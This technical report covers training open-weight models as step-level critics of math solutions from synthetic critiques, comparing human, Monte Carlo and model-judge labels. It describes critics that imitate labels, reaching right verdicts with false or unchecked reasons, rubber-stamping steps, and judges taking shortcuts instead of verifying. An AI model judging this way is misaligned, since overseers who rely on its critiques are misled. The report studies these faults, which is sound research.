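# Training Open Models as Critics on Synthetic Step-Level Critiques: Label Imitation and Filtering

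## What a step-level critic is and what label imitation means

A step-level critic is a language model that reads a problem and a worked solution, checks the solution step by step, and reports where the first mistake is and why it is wrong. Researchers build these critics mostly for mathematics, by training an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and train further, on thousands of example critiques. Other language models write most of these examples, because people who can check competition mathematics line by line are scarce and expensive. A known weakness of this method is that the critic may learn which steps tend to be labeled "wrong" in its training data without learning to check them. This report calls that fault label imitation.

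### One solution, two critiques

Take a small problem. A shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then adds 10% tax. What does the customer pay? A language model answers:

1. The discount is 25% of 40, which is 10.
2. The reduced price is 30.
3. The tax is 10% of 40, which is 4.
4. The total is 34.

The right total is 33, since 10% of 30 is 3. The four lines are a solution, and each line is a step. An error label marks a step in a dataset as right or wrong, whoever or whatever produced the label. Here steps 1 and 2 are right and step 3 is wrong, although its arithmetic (10% of 40 is 4) is correct. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or does not follow from what came before, and "the tax is 4" meets both conditions.

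Step 4 is hard to label because it adds 30 and 4 correctly, but the 4 should not be there. Datasets mostly avoid such cases by labelling steps only up to the first error, and critics follow the same convention. In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) write a critic's output as a sequence (c₁, j₁, …, c_k, j_k, a). Each c is a written critique of one step, each j is 1 for a right step or −1 for a wrong one, and a is the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. For the shirt, a correct output has three written critiques, the judgments 1, 1 and −1, and a = 3. The judgments and the final number make up the verdict, which is the part a program can score.

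Now compare two critiques of step 3. Both end in the verdict "the first error is in step 3".

- The sound critique: "The tax applies to the reduced price of 30, so it should be 3."
- The unsound critique: "10% of 40 is not 4, so the tax is wrong."

A program that compares verdicts with error labels scores both critiques as fully correct, but a reader would not. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is whatever evidence a verifier needs to evaluate the claim. The two critiques make the same claim with different witnesses. Anyone can confirm the sound critique's witness from the wording of the problem, but the unsound critique's witness can be disproved with a calculator. It would also mislead anyone using it to repair the solution, because they would recompute 10% of 40.

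### Process reward models and the two kinds of training

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution, usually with the probability that the step is right. A discriminative PRM outputs only the score. The best-known early example is the model in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), which predicts one token at the end of each step; multiplying the probabilities gives a score for the whole solution. A generative PRM writes out its reasoning before judging. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes one that produces a rationale before every "correct" or "incorrect". A generative PRM is very nearly a step-level critic and differs mostly in how developers use it. They use PRMs to rank or reward solutions, and they use critics both for that and to tell someone what to fix.

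Developers usually train critics with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or both. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model an input and a target text, and adjust its parameters to make the target more probable. For a critic, the input is a problem P with a solution S, the target is a critique C from a teacher model, and training minimises −log P(C | P, S). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own critiques, a rule scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes learning from annotated examples from learning from the model's own generations. The rule in *DeepCritic* gives a critique 1 if its final verdict is correct and 0 if not, so both shirt critiques would get the same score.

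### Why people train critics

Researchers train these critics partly to save money, since a critic that runs on modest hardware can review far more reasoning than a team of annotators can. They also want to address scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a model whose answers its supervisors cannot easily check.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave an early statement of the idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They fine-tuned models at OpenAI on human-written critiques of short summaries, then asked other people to look for flaws in summaries with and without the models' help. People found about 50% more flaws with help. When a summary's writer had planted a flaw to mislead, people found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The study also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could say what the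 flaw was, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two narrowed in larger models.

Later work gives the hope some support in mathematics and code. Yang and colleagues had a 72-billion-parameter model revise its solutions to 500 competition problems using critiques from a model they had trained as a critic, a tenth of its size. Accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, whereas critiques from the same small model before training had lowered it to 76.2%. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), small critics trained on critiques from a strong proprietary model raised the rates at which six coding agents resolved real software issues by 5.6% to 16.0%.

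Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) go further in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, arguing that a critic need not be able to solve or judge the task, as long as it gives the stronger model a direction that isn't misleading. Their evidence is mixed. On a test of instruction-following, at least one of sixteen answers was right for 77.8% of prompts without critiques and for 90.8% with them. But the figure was still 88.0% when they reused critiques chosen, where possible, for having turned a right answer into a wrong one. Much of the gain probably comes from the second attempt rather than the critique's content.

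### Label imitation

Label imitation is predicting error labels from cues that correlate with them in the training data, without checking the step. Suppose the training data contain many discount-and-tax problems, and most of the wrong solutions make their mistake at the step that applies the second percentage. A critic can then score well by labeling that step wrong in every problem of this type. It still has to write a reason before its verdict, so it might justify "step 3 is wrong" with a false claim such as "10% of 40 is not 4".

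A critique's wording alone doesn't show whether the critic checked the step. A critic might apply the tax rule correctly but explain its verdict badly, or "the tax applies to the reduced price" might be a stock phrase that follows every discount problem in the training set. The difference lies in what the verdict depends on. If we change the problem so that the shop charges its 10% on the full $40, step 3 and the total of 34 become correct, even though the solution is the same. A critic that checks the step will now accept it, while one that judges by the solution's appearance will still reject it.

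This distinguishes label imitation from honest error, in which the critic carries out the check but gets it wrong. For example, it might calculate 10% of 30 as 4 and so approve step 3. Improving the critic's mathematics would fix such errors but might not fix label imitation, because an imitating critic's verdicts may already be right as long as new problems resemble those it was trained on.

Random label noise is a fault in the data, not in the critic. For example, an annotator might mark step 2 of the shirt solution as wrong by mistake. If such mistakes are random, they don't correlate with anything in the text that the critic could learn as a cue, so they make training less efficient without biasing it in any particular direction. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more dangerous. If a labelling procedure regularly marks correct but unusual steps as wrong, the critic can learn to treat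 unusual steps as errors, and it will then agree with the labels but be wrong about the mathematics. Monte Carlo labels, which come from continuing a solution many times and counting how often the answer is right, can have patterned errors of this kind.

There is direct evidence for plausibility as one cue. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that PRMs tend to reward fluent, locally plausible steps more than correct ones. One Qwen model in their comparison accepted 95% of right steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones. They attribute the bias to training data in which right steps far outnumber wrong ones. That fits label imitation, but a model that was weak at mathematics would miss errors too. One of the five models they list also showed the opposite pattern, catching 74% of wrong steps but accepting only 52% of right ones.

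The same model can also verify answers in one setting and not in another. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines models that judge an answer after reading arguments about it, and calls a verdict a "shortcut" if it relies on those arguments without verifying anything. One judge, gpt-oss, verified the answer when the debaters offered no consensus to rely on, but took shortcuts when it had opening statements from both sides, even in cases where its verdict was right. Right verdicts with bad reasons are also common in preference judgments, where *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) puts them at 20–30% of correct verdicts.

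### PRM800K and ProcessBench

Much of the research on critics draws on two datasets. PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with their 2023 paper, is mainly for training. It holds about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote all the solutions. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for ambiguous cases such as a valid step that is a poor idea. In nearly all the data, they stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no reference solution.

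The choice of solutions affects what a critic can learn. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave annotators solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that their best PRM so far had rated highly, because they expected the PRM to learn most from these. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions are correct, but 73.1% of the steps are, because a wrong solution usually has several good steps before the bad one. Rubber-stamping, or approving every step without examining it, would therefore match almost three quarters of the step labels.

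*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests critics on 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to mathematical Olympiads. For each solution, the critic must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. (Steps count from zero, so the label for the shirt would be 2.) Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics located the errors with the help of reference solutions. Each label required three annotators to agree, and the team dropped the roughly 30% of solutions for which three out of five did not. Of the 3,400 solutions, 2,221 contain an error and 1,179 do not. In the part drawn from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of the solutions with a right final answer still had a faulty step.

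The usual score is the ProcessBench F1. Let a be the critic's accuracy on solutions that contain an error, where only the exact step counts, and b its accuracy on solutions without one. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A critic with a = 40% and b = 95% has an F1 of 2 × 0.40 × 0.95 / 1.35, or about 56%. This is lower than the ordinary average of 67.5% because the harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure. A critic that always answers "no error" has a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 is 0, although it would be right on 35% of the whole test set. A critic that always reports an error has b = 0, so its F1 is also 0. On the MATH part of the test, two small models from 2024 came close to these extremes. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct had a = 3.4% and b = 98.3%, for an F1 of 6.5, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a = 41.9% and b = 2.7%, for an F1 of 5.1.

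The measure therefore works for detecting a critic that gives the same answer to everything. It is less reliable for detecting subtler guessing, because the score doesn't depend on the critic's reasons, and both shirt critiques would count as correct. Errors in ProcessBench also cluster in the early steps, so a critic could get some answers right by judging from a solution's general look that it was bad and then naming an early step, without checking anything.

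## Where the error labels come from

Every known way of producing error labels makes mistakes that follow a pattern, which a critic can learn as a cue. Developers have used human annotators, a calculation based on finishing the solution many times, and a second language model acting as judge. Some recent methods also do without an answer key. (Developers can also have a model insert an error on purpose, in which case they already know where it is.)

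### Human annotators

An annotator reads a problem and a model's solution and marks the first wrong step. Some annotators get more help than others. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), an early study of step labels, annotators saw a full reference solution and looked for the first "major mistake", meaning a step that was incorrect or that someone would have to undo before reaching the right answer. The team then dropped about 20% of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

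Lightman and colleagues gave PRM800K's annotators no reference solution, because it might have biased them toward one solution path. To join the project, annotators had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions.

PRM800K's labeling instructions introduce one systematic error. To avoid a negative label, a step had to be correct, reasonable in context, and limited to computations that were easy to verify. A correct step that skipped several lines of algebra could therefore get the same label as a false one. A critic trained on these labels may learn to reject correct steps that skip too much work, which is sensible if the goal is readable solutions but not if the goal is to check the mathematics.

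People also overlook errors. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), which studied a different task, two experts checked texts for contradictions and then discussed the cases they disagreed on. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from 1 (consistent) to 0 (contradictory), which suggests that contradictions are easy to miss at first. If the same holds for mathematics, human labels err toward marking steps correct.

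### Monte Carlo continuation

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotator with a calculation. It needs the problem, its correct final answer, the solution up to the step in question, and a language model called the completer. The completer finishes the solution k times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The idea comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from game-playing programs. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

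- Hard label: 1 if at least one of the k continuations reaches the right answer, otherwise 0.
- Soft label: the share of the k continuations that reach it.

The hard rule counts a step as wrong only if every continuation fails. *Math-Shepherd* used k = 8 and a 7-billion-parameter completer to label about 440,000 solutions without human annotators.

Suppose the completer has a probability p of reaching the right answer from a given step. All k continuations fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

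P(label = "correct") = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Step 3 of the shirt solution wrongly puts the tax at 4. Most continuations will add 4 to 30 and answer 34, but suppose 20% correct the error by taxing the reduced price and reach the right answer, 33. With k = 8, the chance that all eight continuations fail is 0.8^8, or 17%, so the rule labels this wrong step correct 83% of the time.

Now take a right step on a hard problem that the completer solves only 10% of the time, and assume the step doesn't change its chances. All eight continuations fail with probability 0.9^8, so the rule labels this right step wrong 43% of the time. Changing k reduces one error and increases the other:

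| Continuations (k) | Wrong step, 20% recover: labelled correct | Right step, 10% succeed: labelled wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 66% |
| 8 | 83% | 43% |
| 16 | 97% | 19% |

This probably explains a result in *Math-Shepherd*. The team hand-labelled 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with k = 4 but became less accurate as k grew, which the team attributed to wrong steps being labelled correct.

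The labels are less accurate on harder problems. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in part of PRM800K's test set. Accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across seven completers. *Math-Shepherd* had found that larger completers gave better labels, but here a 32-billion-parameter general model (63.1%) did slightly worse than a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model (65.5%).

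A large k can also leave very few steps with a "wrong" label. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a dataset of 565,096 solutions to problems with images, labelled with k = 16. Only 3.57% of its 3.17 million steps are labelled wrong, so a critic that approved every step would match more than 96% of the labels. Li and colleagues argue that approved steps with very few successful continuations are often actually wrong. They also trained PRMs on different quarters of the data. Choosing solutions that mixed right and wrong steps produced a better PRM than choosing those with low success rates, and both beat a random quarter. The first two quarters had similar shares of "wrong" labels (11.0% and 12.6%).

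### Correctness and the chance of future success

The main problem with these labels is that they depend on the completer as well as on the step. A stronger completer would produce different labels for the same text, even though the step's correctness would be unchanged. Sampling more continuations wouldn't fix this, because with unlimited continuations the soft label would equal p exactly, and p itself depends on the completer.

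*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes process reward models (PRMs) from value models. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. Monte Carlo labels are training data for a value model. *Math-Shepherd* explicitly defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer. That definition is reasonable for choosing between solutions, but it doesn't suit a critic that has to locate the mistake.

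The direction of the error also varies with the problem. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran Monte Carlo labelling on ProcessBench with four completers and compared the results with the human labels. The method placed the first error too early mostly on problems that the completer rarely solved. The problems on which it placed the error too late depended on the completer. For a strong Qwen model, they were mostly ones it usually solved, because it could repair the first mistake and failed only after more had accumulated. For a Llama model, the late placements were spread more evenly.

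If hard problems tend to get early error labels, a critic can imitate some of those labels by predicting them from how hard the problem looks.

Xie and colleagues give examples of a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels scoring a correct step too low and an incorrect step too high. The PRM gave 40.3 out of 100 to a step that correctly converted 212 in base 3 to 23, and 88.9 to a step that treated 481 as prime, though 481 is 13 × 37.

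### A model as judge

Developers can instead prompt a language model to label each step as correct or incorrect, with or without giving it the correct answer. This doesn't require generating continuations, but the labels will include the model's errors, which tend to be incorrect steps marked as correct.

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, to label the errors. As a critic on ProcessBench, it accepted between 91% and 97% of the correct solutions, depending on the source of the problems. It found the first error in 63% of the flawed solutions to GSM8K problems, but in only 37% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. It will therefore miss many errors when labeling, especially on hard problems.

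### The three kinds of label compared

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of label. They tested the PRMs on ProcessBench and on best-of-8 selection, in which a PRM picks one of eight solutions to a problem and scores a point if the final answer is right. OlympiadBench, in the table, is another of ProcessBench's Olympiad-level sources.

| Labels | Training solutions | Average ProcessBench F1 | OlympiadBench errors found | OlympiadBench right solutions accepted | Best-of-8 accuracy |
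|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% | 64.9% |

Monte Carlo and the judge labelled the same solutions, so the comparison between them is well controlled. The human labels are on different solutions, most of them chosen because they were convincing but wrong, and the human labels' ten-point lead over the judge may partly come from that choice. Still, the PRM trained on the human labels also did best on the harder Olympiad problems, even though its training set was less than a third the size of the other one and contained only problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

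The two middle columns show that each PRM reproduces the systematic error of the method that labeled its training data. The Monte Carlo PRM rejected most of the right solutions to Olympiad problems, as the arithmetic predicts when the completer seldom succeeds. The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted nearly everything. It found 24.7% of the errors in this set, while the judge itself found 38.7%, so training seems to have made the PRM more lenient than the judge.

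The order is reversed on best-of-8 selection, but the differences are small, and all three PRMs did worse than taking the most common of the eight answers, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the many solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Best-of-8 counts such a solution as a success, so a PRM isn't penalized for overlooking the fault. On the solutions of this kind in ProcessBench, a PRM trained on PRM800K found the error in 38.2% on average, compared with 3.8% for one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

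Another result fits the idea that Monte Carlo PRMs predict success. To rank whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores somehow. For PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, using only the last step's score worked better than taking the product or the minimum, while for the other two kinds of label it worked worse. If each score is a forecast of the final answer, the last one should be the best, because it draws on the whole solution. (In several published PRMs, the lowest score also tends to fall on the last step.)

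The choice of test also helps explain an earlier disagreement. *Math-Shepherd* reported that its automatic labels beat PRM800K on MATH, but it measured this by selecting among up to 256 solutions and counting correct answers. It also had four times as much data as PRM800K, and its training solutions came from models more like the ones it tested on.

### Thresholds and soft labels

Because the hard rule accepts so many wrong steps, Zhang and colleagues tested whether requiring more successful continuations would help. Using three million training examples with k = 8, they raised the threshold from 1/8 to 7/8 in steps of one eighth. Results on both tests got worse as the threshold rose, and they recommend calling a step wrong only when no continuation succeeds.

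In the invented example, if the rule requires four successes out of eight, the wrong step with a 20% recovery rate passes only 6% of the time instead of 83%. But the right step on the hard problem is labeled "wrong" 99.5% of the time. Even a right step from which half of all continuations succeed is labeled "wrong" 36% of the time. This suggests that with a stricter threshold, the label mostly measures how easy the problem is.

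Soft labels didn't help, although they keep more information. Before filtering, Zhang and colleagues found little difference between hard and soft labels, and the *Math-Shepherd* team had also found the difference negligible. Zhang and colleagues then applied consensus filtering, which keeps only the examples on which the Monte Carlo labels and a judge agree about the error. This halved the data to 1.5 million examples, and on those, hard labels did substantially better than soft ones.

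The paper describes two problems with soft labels. Many fully correct steps get labels below 1, which blurs the line between correct and incorrect steps. Eight continuations also give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

### Repairing Monte Carlo labels

Later work tries to remove some of the error in Monte Carlo labels while keeping their cost low. *SCAN* does this without a stronger model. Ding and colleagues first measure the completer's self-confidence, which is how often it solves each problem from the beginning. They keep the problems with high self-confidence, accept solutions with right answers as fully correct, and run continuations only on those with wrong answers. For steps just before the apparent first error, they then divide the success rate of the continuations by the self-confidence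 and cap the result at 1. If 3 of 8 continuations succeed on a problem that the completer solves 40% of the time, the label is 0.375 / 0.40, or 0.94. On a problem it solves 90% of the time, the same count gives 0.42, because the step seems to have greatly lowered the completer's chance of success.

With 101,000 examples from a 1.5-billion-parameter completer, the resulting PRM had an average F1 of 56.8. With 197,000 examples from three completers it reached 59.1, compared with 56.5 for human labels. (Ding and colleagues also describe this as a rise from 19.9, but that was the score of an untrained model prompted as a judge. The plain Monte Carlo PRM's 40.1 is a fairer baseline.)

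The average gain over human labels comes from the easier problems. On the harder problems in OlympiadBench, the better *SCAN* model scored 45.9, against 50.7 for human labels, and accepted only 47.8% of the correct solutions. It rejects too many either because errors remain in the labels or because its training data left out hard problems.

Xie and colleagues first address wrong steps that get credit because a continuation repairs them. A judge model reads each successful continuation and counts it as a failure if a later step explicitly corrects the step being labeled. In the shirt example, a continuation that said "the tax should be 3" would no longer count in favor of step 3. This raised label accuracy for every completer, by up to 10 percentage points, and PRMs trained on 128,000 solutions improved from an average F1 of 30.4 to 44.3.

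The second stage uses the PRM to revise its own training labels. After a round of training, the PRM scores every step again. If its score differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label, and training repeats. After three rounds, F1 reached 57.4.

This second stage assumes that a large disagreement is more likely to mean a bad label than a bad prediction. Xie and colleagues justify this by the low level of noise after the first stage, but they measured the corrected labels as still only 67% to 71% accurate, which leaves some doubt about the assumption. A PRM that had learned to treat unusual steps as errors, for example, could overwrite labels that marked those steps as correct.

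They also credit this stage with correcting the labels of right steps that had been marked wrong, but the test results give only limited support for this. On OlympiadBench, the share of errors the PRM found rose from 12.6% with plain Monte Carlo labels to 35.8% at the end, while the share of right solutions it accepted rose only from 60.1% to 60.5%. On Omni-MATH, the share of right solutions it accepted rose more, from 54.6% to 61.9%.

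### Labels without an answer key

Monte Carlo labels require problems with a known, checkable answer. *ScalePRM* instead has a 32-billion-parameter model verify each solution 16 times, and labels each step by majority vote. PRMs trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 63.9 for PRMs trained on labels from a single verification. The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the synthetic labels. Their labels matched the majority vote on 89% of the steps and a single verification on 76%.

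Labels from a judge that saw the correct answer gave an F1 of 66.4, slightly below the vote. *ScalePRM* attributes this to anchoring, where a judge that knows the answer approves flawed steps when the solution ends correctly and rejects sound ones when it doesn't. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the judge with the answer appears to have verified each solution only once. Among single verifications, seeing the answer raised F1 by 2.5 points. A vote among judges that had all seen the answer would be a better test.

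Majority voting over a judge's repeated verdicts corrects its occasional errors but not the ones it makes regularly. If the verdicts are independent and each is right 70% of the time for a certain kind of step, a majority of 15 verdicts will be right 95% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 21% of the time. Voting makes the labels more consistent in both cases, so the judge's regular errors become easier for a critic to learn.

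In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) insert a plus or minus sign after each step and read off the probability that a language model assigns to each sign, instead of asking the judge for a verdict. For the shirt solution, suppose the model assigns 95% to a plus after step 1, 90% to a plus after step 2, and 60% to a minus after step 3. The score for "first error in step 3" is the logarithm of the product 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, which is about 0.51. If a plus gets the remaining 40% after step 3 and 50% after step 4, the score for "no error" is the logarithm of 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.50, which is about 0.17. Training then favors error positions with high scores.

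Gadetsky and colleagues score many solutions together in one long text, so that the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Their PRM averaged an F1 of about 48 across the four parts of ProcessBench, up from about 37 for the same base model scoring each solution alone. That is still well below the best results with other labels, but a small mathematics model trained with the PRM's scores as its reward was about 4 points more accurate on average than one rewarded for correct final answers.

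The joint score could become very high when every solution in the text had the same label, regardless of where the errors were. The language model was continuing the pattern of labels, much as an imitating critic would, so Gadetsky and colleagues had to add a correction.

### What a perfect fit would teach

Suppose a critic had unlimited data and fitted each kind of label perfectly. With hard Monte Carlo labels, it would learn the probability that at least one of k continuations succeeds. For the two invented steps with k = 8, it would give the wrong step an 83% chance of being correct and the right step a 57% chance. If it accepted every step it rated above 50%, it would accept any step, right or wrong, from which the completer succeeds more than about 8.3% of the time. Better training wouldn't change this, because the critic already predicts the labels correctly. With soft labels, it would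 learn p itself, and so would rate a repairable error on an easy problem above a sound step on a hard one.

A critic that perfectly fitted a judge's labels would become a copy of the judge. If the judge were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the critic would average an F1 of 61.2 on ProcessBench and miss the same errors. Majority votes would teach it the judge's most common label for each step, and the plus-and-minus method would teach it where the base model rates an error most plausible. Human labels would bring it closest to real checking, but it would still reject correct steps that are hard to verify and approve errors that annotators usually miss. In every case, it would score perfectly on new labels from the same source, so testing on those labels couldn't reveal these faults.

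## How the critiques are written

A teacher model turns a labeled solution into a training example by writing a critique of it. The critic learns to produce that critique from the problem P and the solution S, the only inputs it will have when people use it.

Developers often give the teacher a hint H in addition to P and S. The hint may be the right answer, a reference solution, the error label or a description of the mistake. A critique written with a hint is called a hinted critique. The teacher writes the critique C from P, S and H, but developers remove H before training, so training still minimises −log P(C | P, S).

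Removing the hint does no harm if the hint only helped the teacher notice something visible in the problem and solution, because the critic can learn to notice it too. But if the critique states something the teacher simply read in the hint, the critic may learn only to guess it.

### Teachers without a hint

In *DeepCritic*, Yang and colleagues gave their teacher, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, no hint. They took solutions from PRM800K, counted its neutral steps as right, and had the teacher write in three stages:

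1. Initial critique: The prompt contains the whole solution but asks about one step only, because asking about every step at once tended to produce very brief critiques.
2. In-depth critique: The teacher reads its initial critique, then either checks the step in a different way or looks for flaws in what it wrote.
3. Merging: The teacher combines the two texts into one, guided by two hand-written examples.

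In the merging prompt, Yang and colleagues ask for a critique that reads as if the model wrote it "in one go", with reflective phrases joining the parts. This produced about 4,500 long critiques in which a first check leads to a second, which sometimes overturns it. They kept only in-depth critiques that agreed with the labels, so the labels still had some influence.

The initial critiques misjudged 3% of the right steps in the finished set (738 of 23,706) and 14% of the wrong ones (565 of 4,100). The teacher's overall error rate was probably higher, since these counts leave out the discarded solutions. Because each critique stops at the first wrong step, 4,100 wrong steps mean that about nine in ten solutions in the set contain an error, and a critic trained on it could learn to expect one.

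Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on this set of unhinted critiques raised its average F1 across six test sets from 34.1 to 54.1, close to the 72-billion-parameter teacher's 54.6.

Longer critiques are not always sounder, though. The opening example in *DeepCritic* concerns four consecutive positive even integers, starting with x, whose sum 4x + 12 is a perfect square y². One step of the solution claims that y − 2 and y + 2 must both be divisible by 4. A 7-billion-parameter model not trained as a critic approves the step in two sentences. The finished critic, also trained with reinforcement learning, argues at length that the claim is too strong and that y only has to be even. Yang and colleagues present this as the better critique, but the step's claim is true. The critic overlooked that x is even, which makes y²/4 = x + 3 odd. So y is twice an odd number, and y − 2 and y + 2 are both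 multiples of 4. The solution omits this argument, which may be why the step counts as an error.

*Critic-CoT* (Zheng, Lou and colleagues, 2024) also gives the teacher no hint, but lets it try repeatedly. GPT-4-Turbo critiques a solution step by step and rewrites it from the first wrong step. If the verdict or the new answer conflicts with the known answer, GPT-4-Turbo starts again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The student learns to do in one attempt what took the teacher several, so it could in principle surpass the teacher's usual performance. If the teacher never catches the error in a solution, however, that solution provides no training example.

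### Rubber-stamping

Teachers without hints tend to approve steps without really examining them. Yang and colleagues noticed that many initial critiques follow the logic of the step and repeat its calculation. This catches arithmetic errors but not a wrong choice of calculation. For the shirt solution, such a critique of step 3 would be: "The tax is 10% of 40. 10% of 40 is 4. This step is correct." This doesn't check whether 40 is the amount to tax.

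*DeepCritic* shows how lenient models can be when they haven't been trained as critics. On PRM800K's test set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted 81.7% of correct solutions but located only 15.2% of the errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version specialised for mathematics, accepted 88.9% and located 10.9%, so extra training in solving problems didn't make it a better critic.

Stronger teachers also misjudge many steps. In *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4-turbo critiqued solutions without a hint, and its judgments matched existing labels on 85.1% of steps for GSM8K but only 59.7% for the harder MATH problems. Some of the GSM8K disagreements may be due to wrong labels, because they came from the *Math-Shepherd* data and its Monte Carlo method.

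### A reference solution as the hint

In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) show the teacher a correct solution to the same problem to keep it from approving solutions without checking them. Their method, SCRIT, uses Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as both teacher and student, so any improvement must come from the reference solutions and the selection of critiques, not from a stronger model.

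Tang and colleagues collected solutions from seven models and kept problems that had at least one right and one wrong solution. They paired each wrong solution with a random right one, and each right solution with a different right one. The teacher then goes through four stages:

1. It analyses the reference solution, listing the key concepts, the crucial steps and likely pitfalls.
2. It uses this analysis to critique the other solution step by step, stopping at the first error.
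3. It states whether the solution is right and, if not, which step is the first wrong one.
4. It writes a corrected solution, keeping the steps before the error.

The training target contains only the output of stages 2 to 4, so the critic is trained without the reference or the teacher's analysis of what the problem required. Of 665,000 solutions, 342,000 passed a check on the corrections, and Tang and colleagues trained on a balanced set of 170,000.

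The references can be wrong. SCRIT accepts a solution as a reference if its final answer matches one computed with other models. In a manual check of 100 of these computed answers, about 85% were right. A reference with a wrong answer could lead the teacher to reject a correct solution.

Tang and colleagues first tested whether the trained critic could correct solutions. When all the solutions were wrong by design, 50.0% of its corrections had the right answer, compared with 39.7% before training. With an even mix of right and wrong solutions, the figure was 62.1%, up from 57.7%. The gain was smallest when the model corrected its own solutions (62.9%, up from 61.7%).

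They also measured how well the critic located errors in PRM800K and ProcessBench, where average F1 rose from 37.8 to 45.0. These scores aren't comparable with the usual ProcessBench F1, because the critic also had to produce a successful correction and its step number was allowed to be off by one. The gain was large on the GSM8K problems (68.9 to 80.2) and very small on PRM800K (23.7 to 24.6).

Tang and colleagues required a correction because critics sometimes named the labeled step without understanding the mistake. In one problem about handshakes, a critic correctly identified step 2, but its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12.

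*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hint for GSM8K. In one example, the trained verifier seems to have learned to do without the hint. In the problem, Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 a month each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution prices the pair at $8. The verifier rejects this and gives an "Expected Answer", a phrase that probably comes from the teacher's comparisons with a reference. The verifier has no reference, but it correctly calculates that the two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it.

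Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, do more to hide the hint. They show the teacher the correct solution but tell it not to mention "ground truth", "correct answer" or "official solution". The critique therefore reads like an independent check, whether or not the teacher made one. Verifiers fine-tuned on these critiques were about as accurate as a majority vote among 16 answers. For answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 55.5% with the verifier and 55.7% with the vote. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 62.2% with the verifier and 61.8% with the vote. Clearer gains came only after reinforcement learning.

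Another approach is to train the critic to write the hint itself. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four models each list the flaws in a response, then has GPT-4 grade the items and merge the good ones. The teachers see a task description, evaluation criteria and a reference response. Lan and colleagues put these before the critique in the training target, so the critic has to write its own reference before critiquing. They left out references for mathematics and code because critiques written with them were too alike.

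How the teacher uses a reference also matters. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), models were shown extra material and assigned probabilities to the words of an existing solution. When the material was a reference solution, the probabilities didn't respond specifically to the error, and the reference was no more useful than uninformative text. When it was a critique, the probabilities changed where the critique located the error. This fits SCRIT's decision to have the teacher write an analysis first, although a teacher that writes can compare two solutions in ways that one assigning probabilities cannot.

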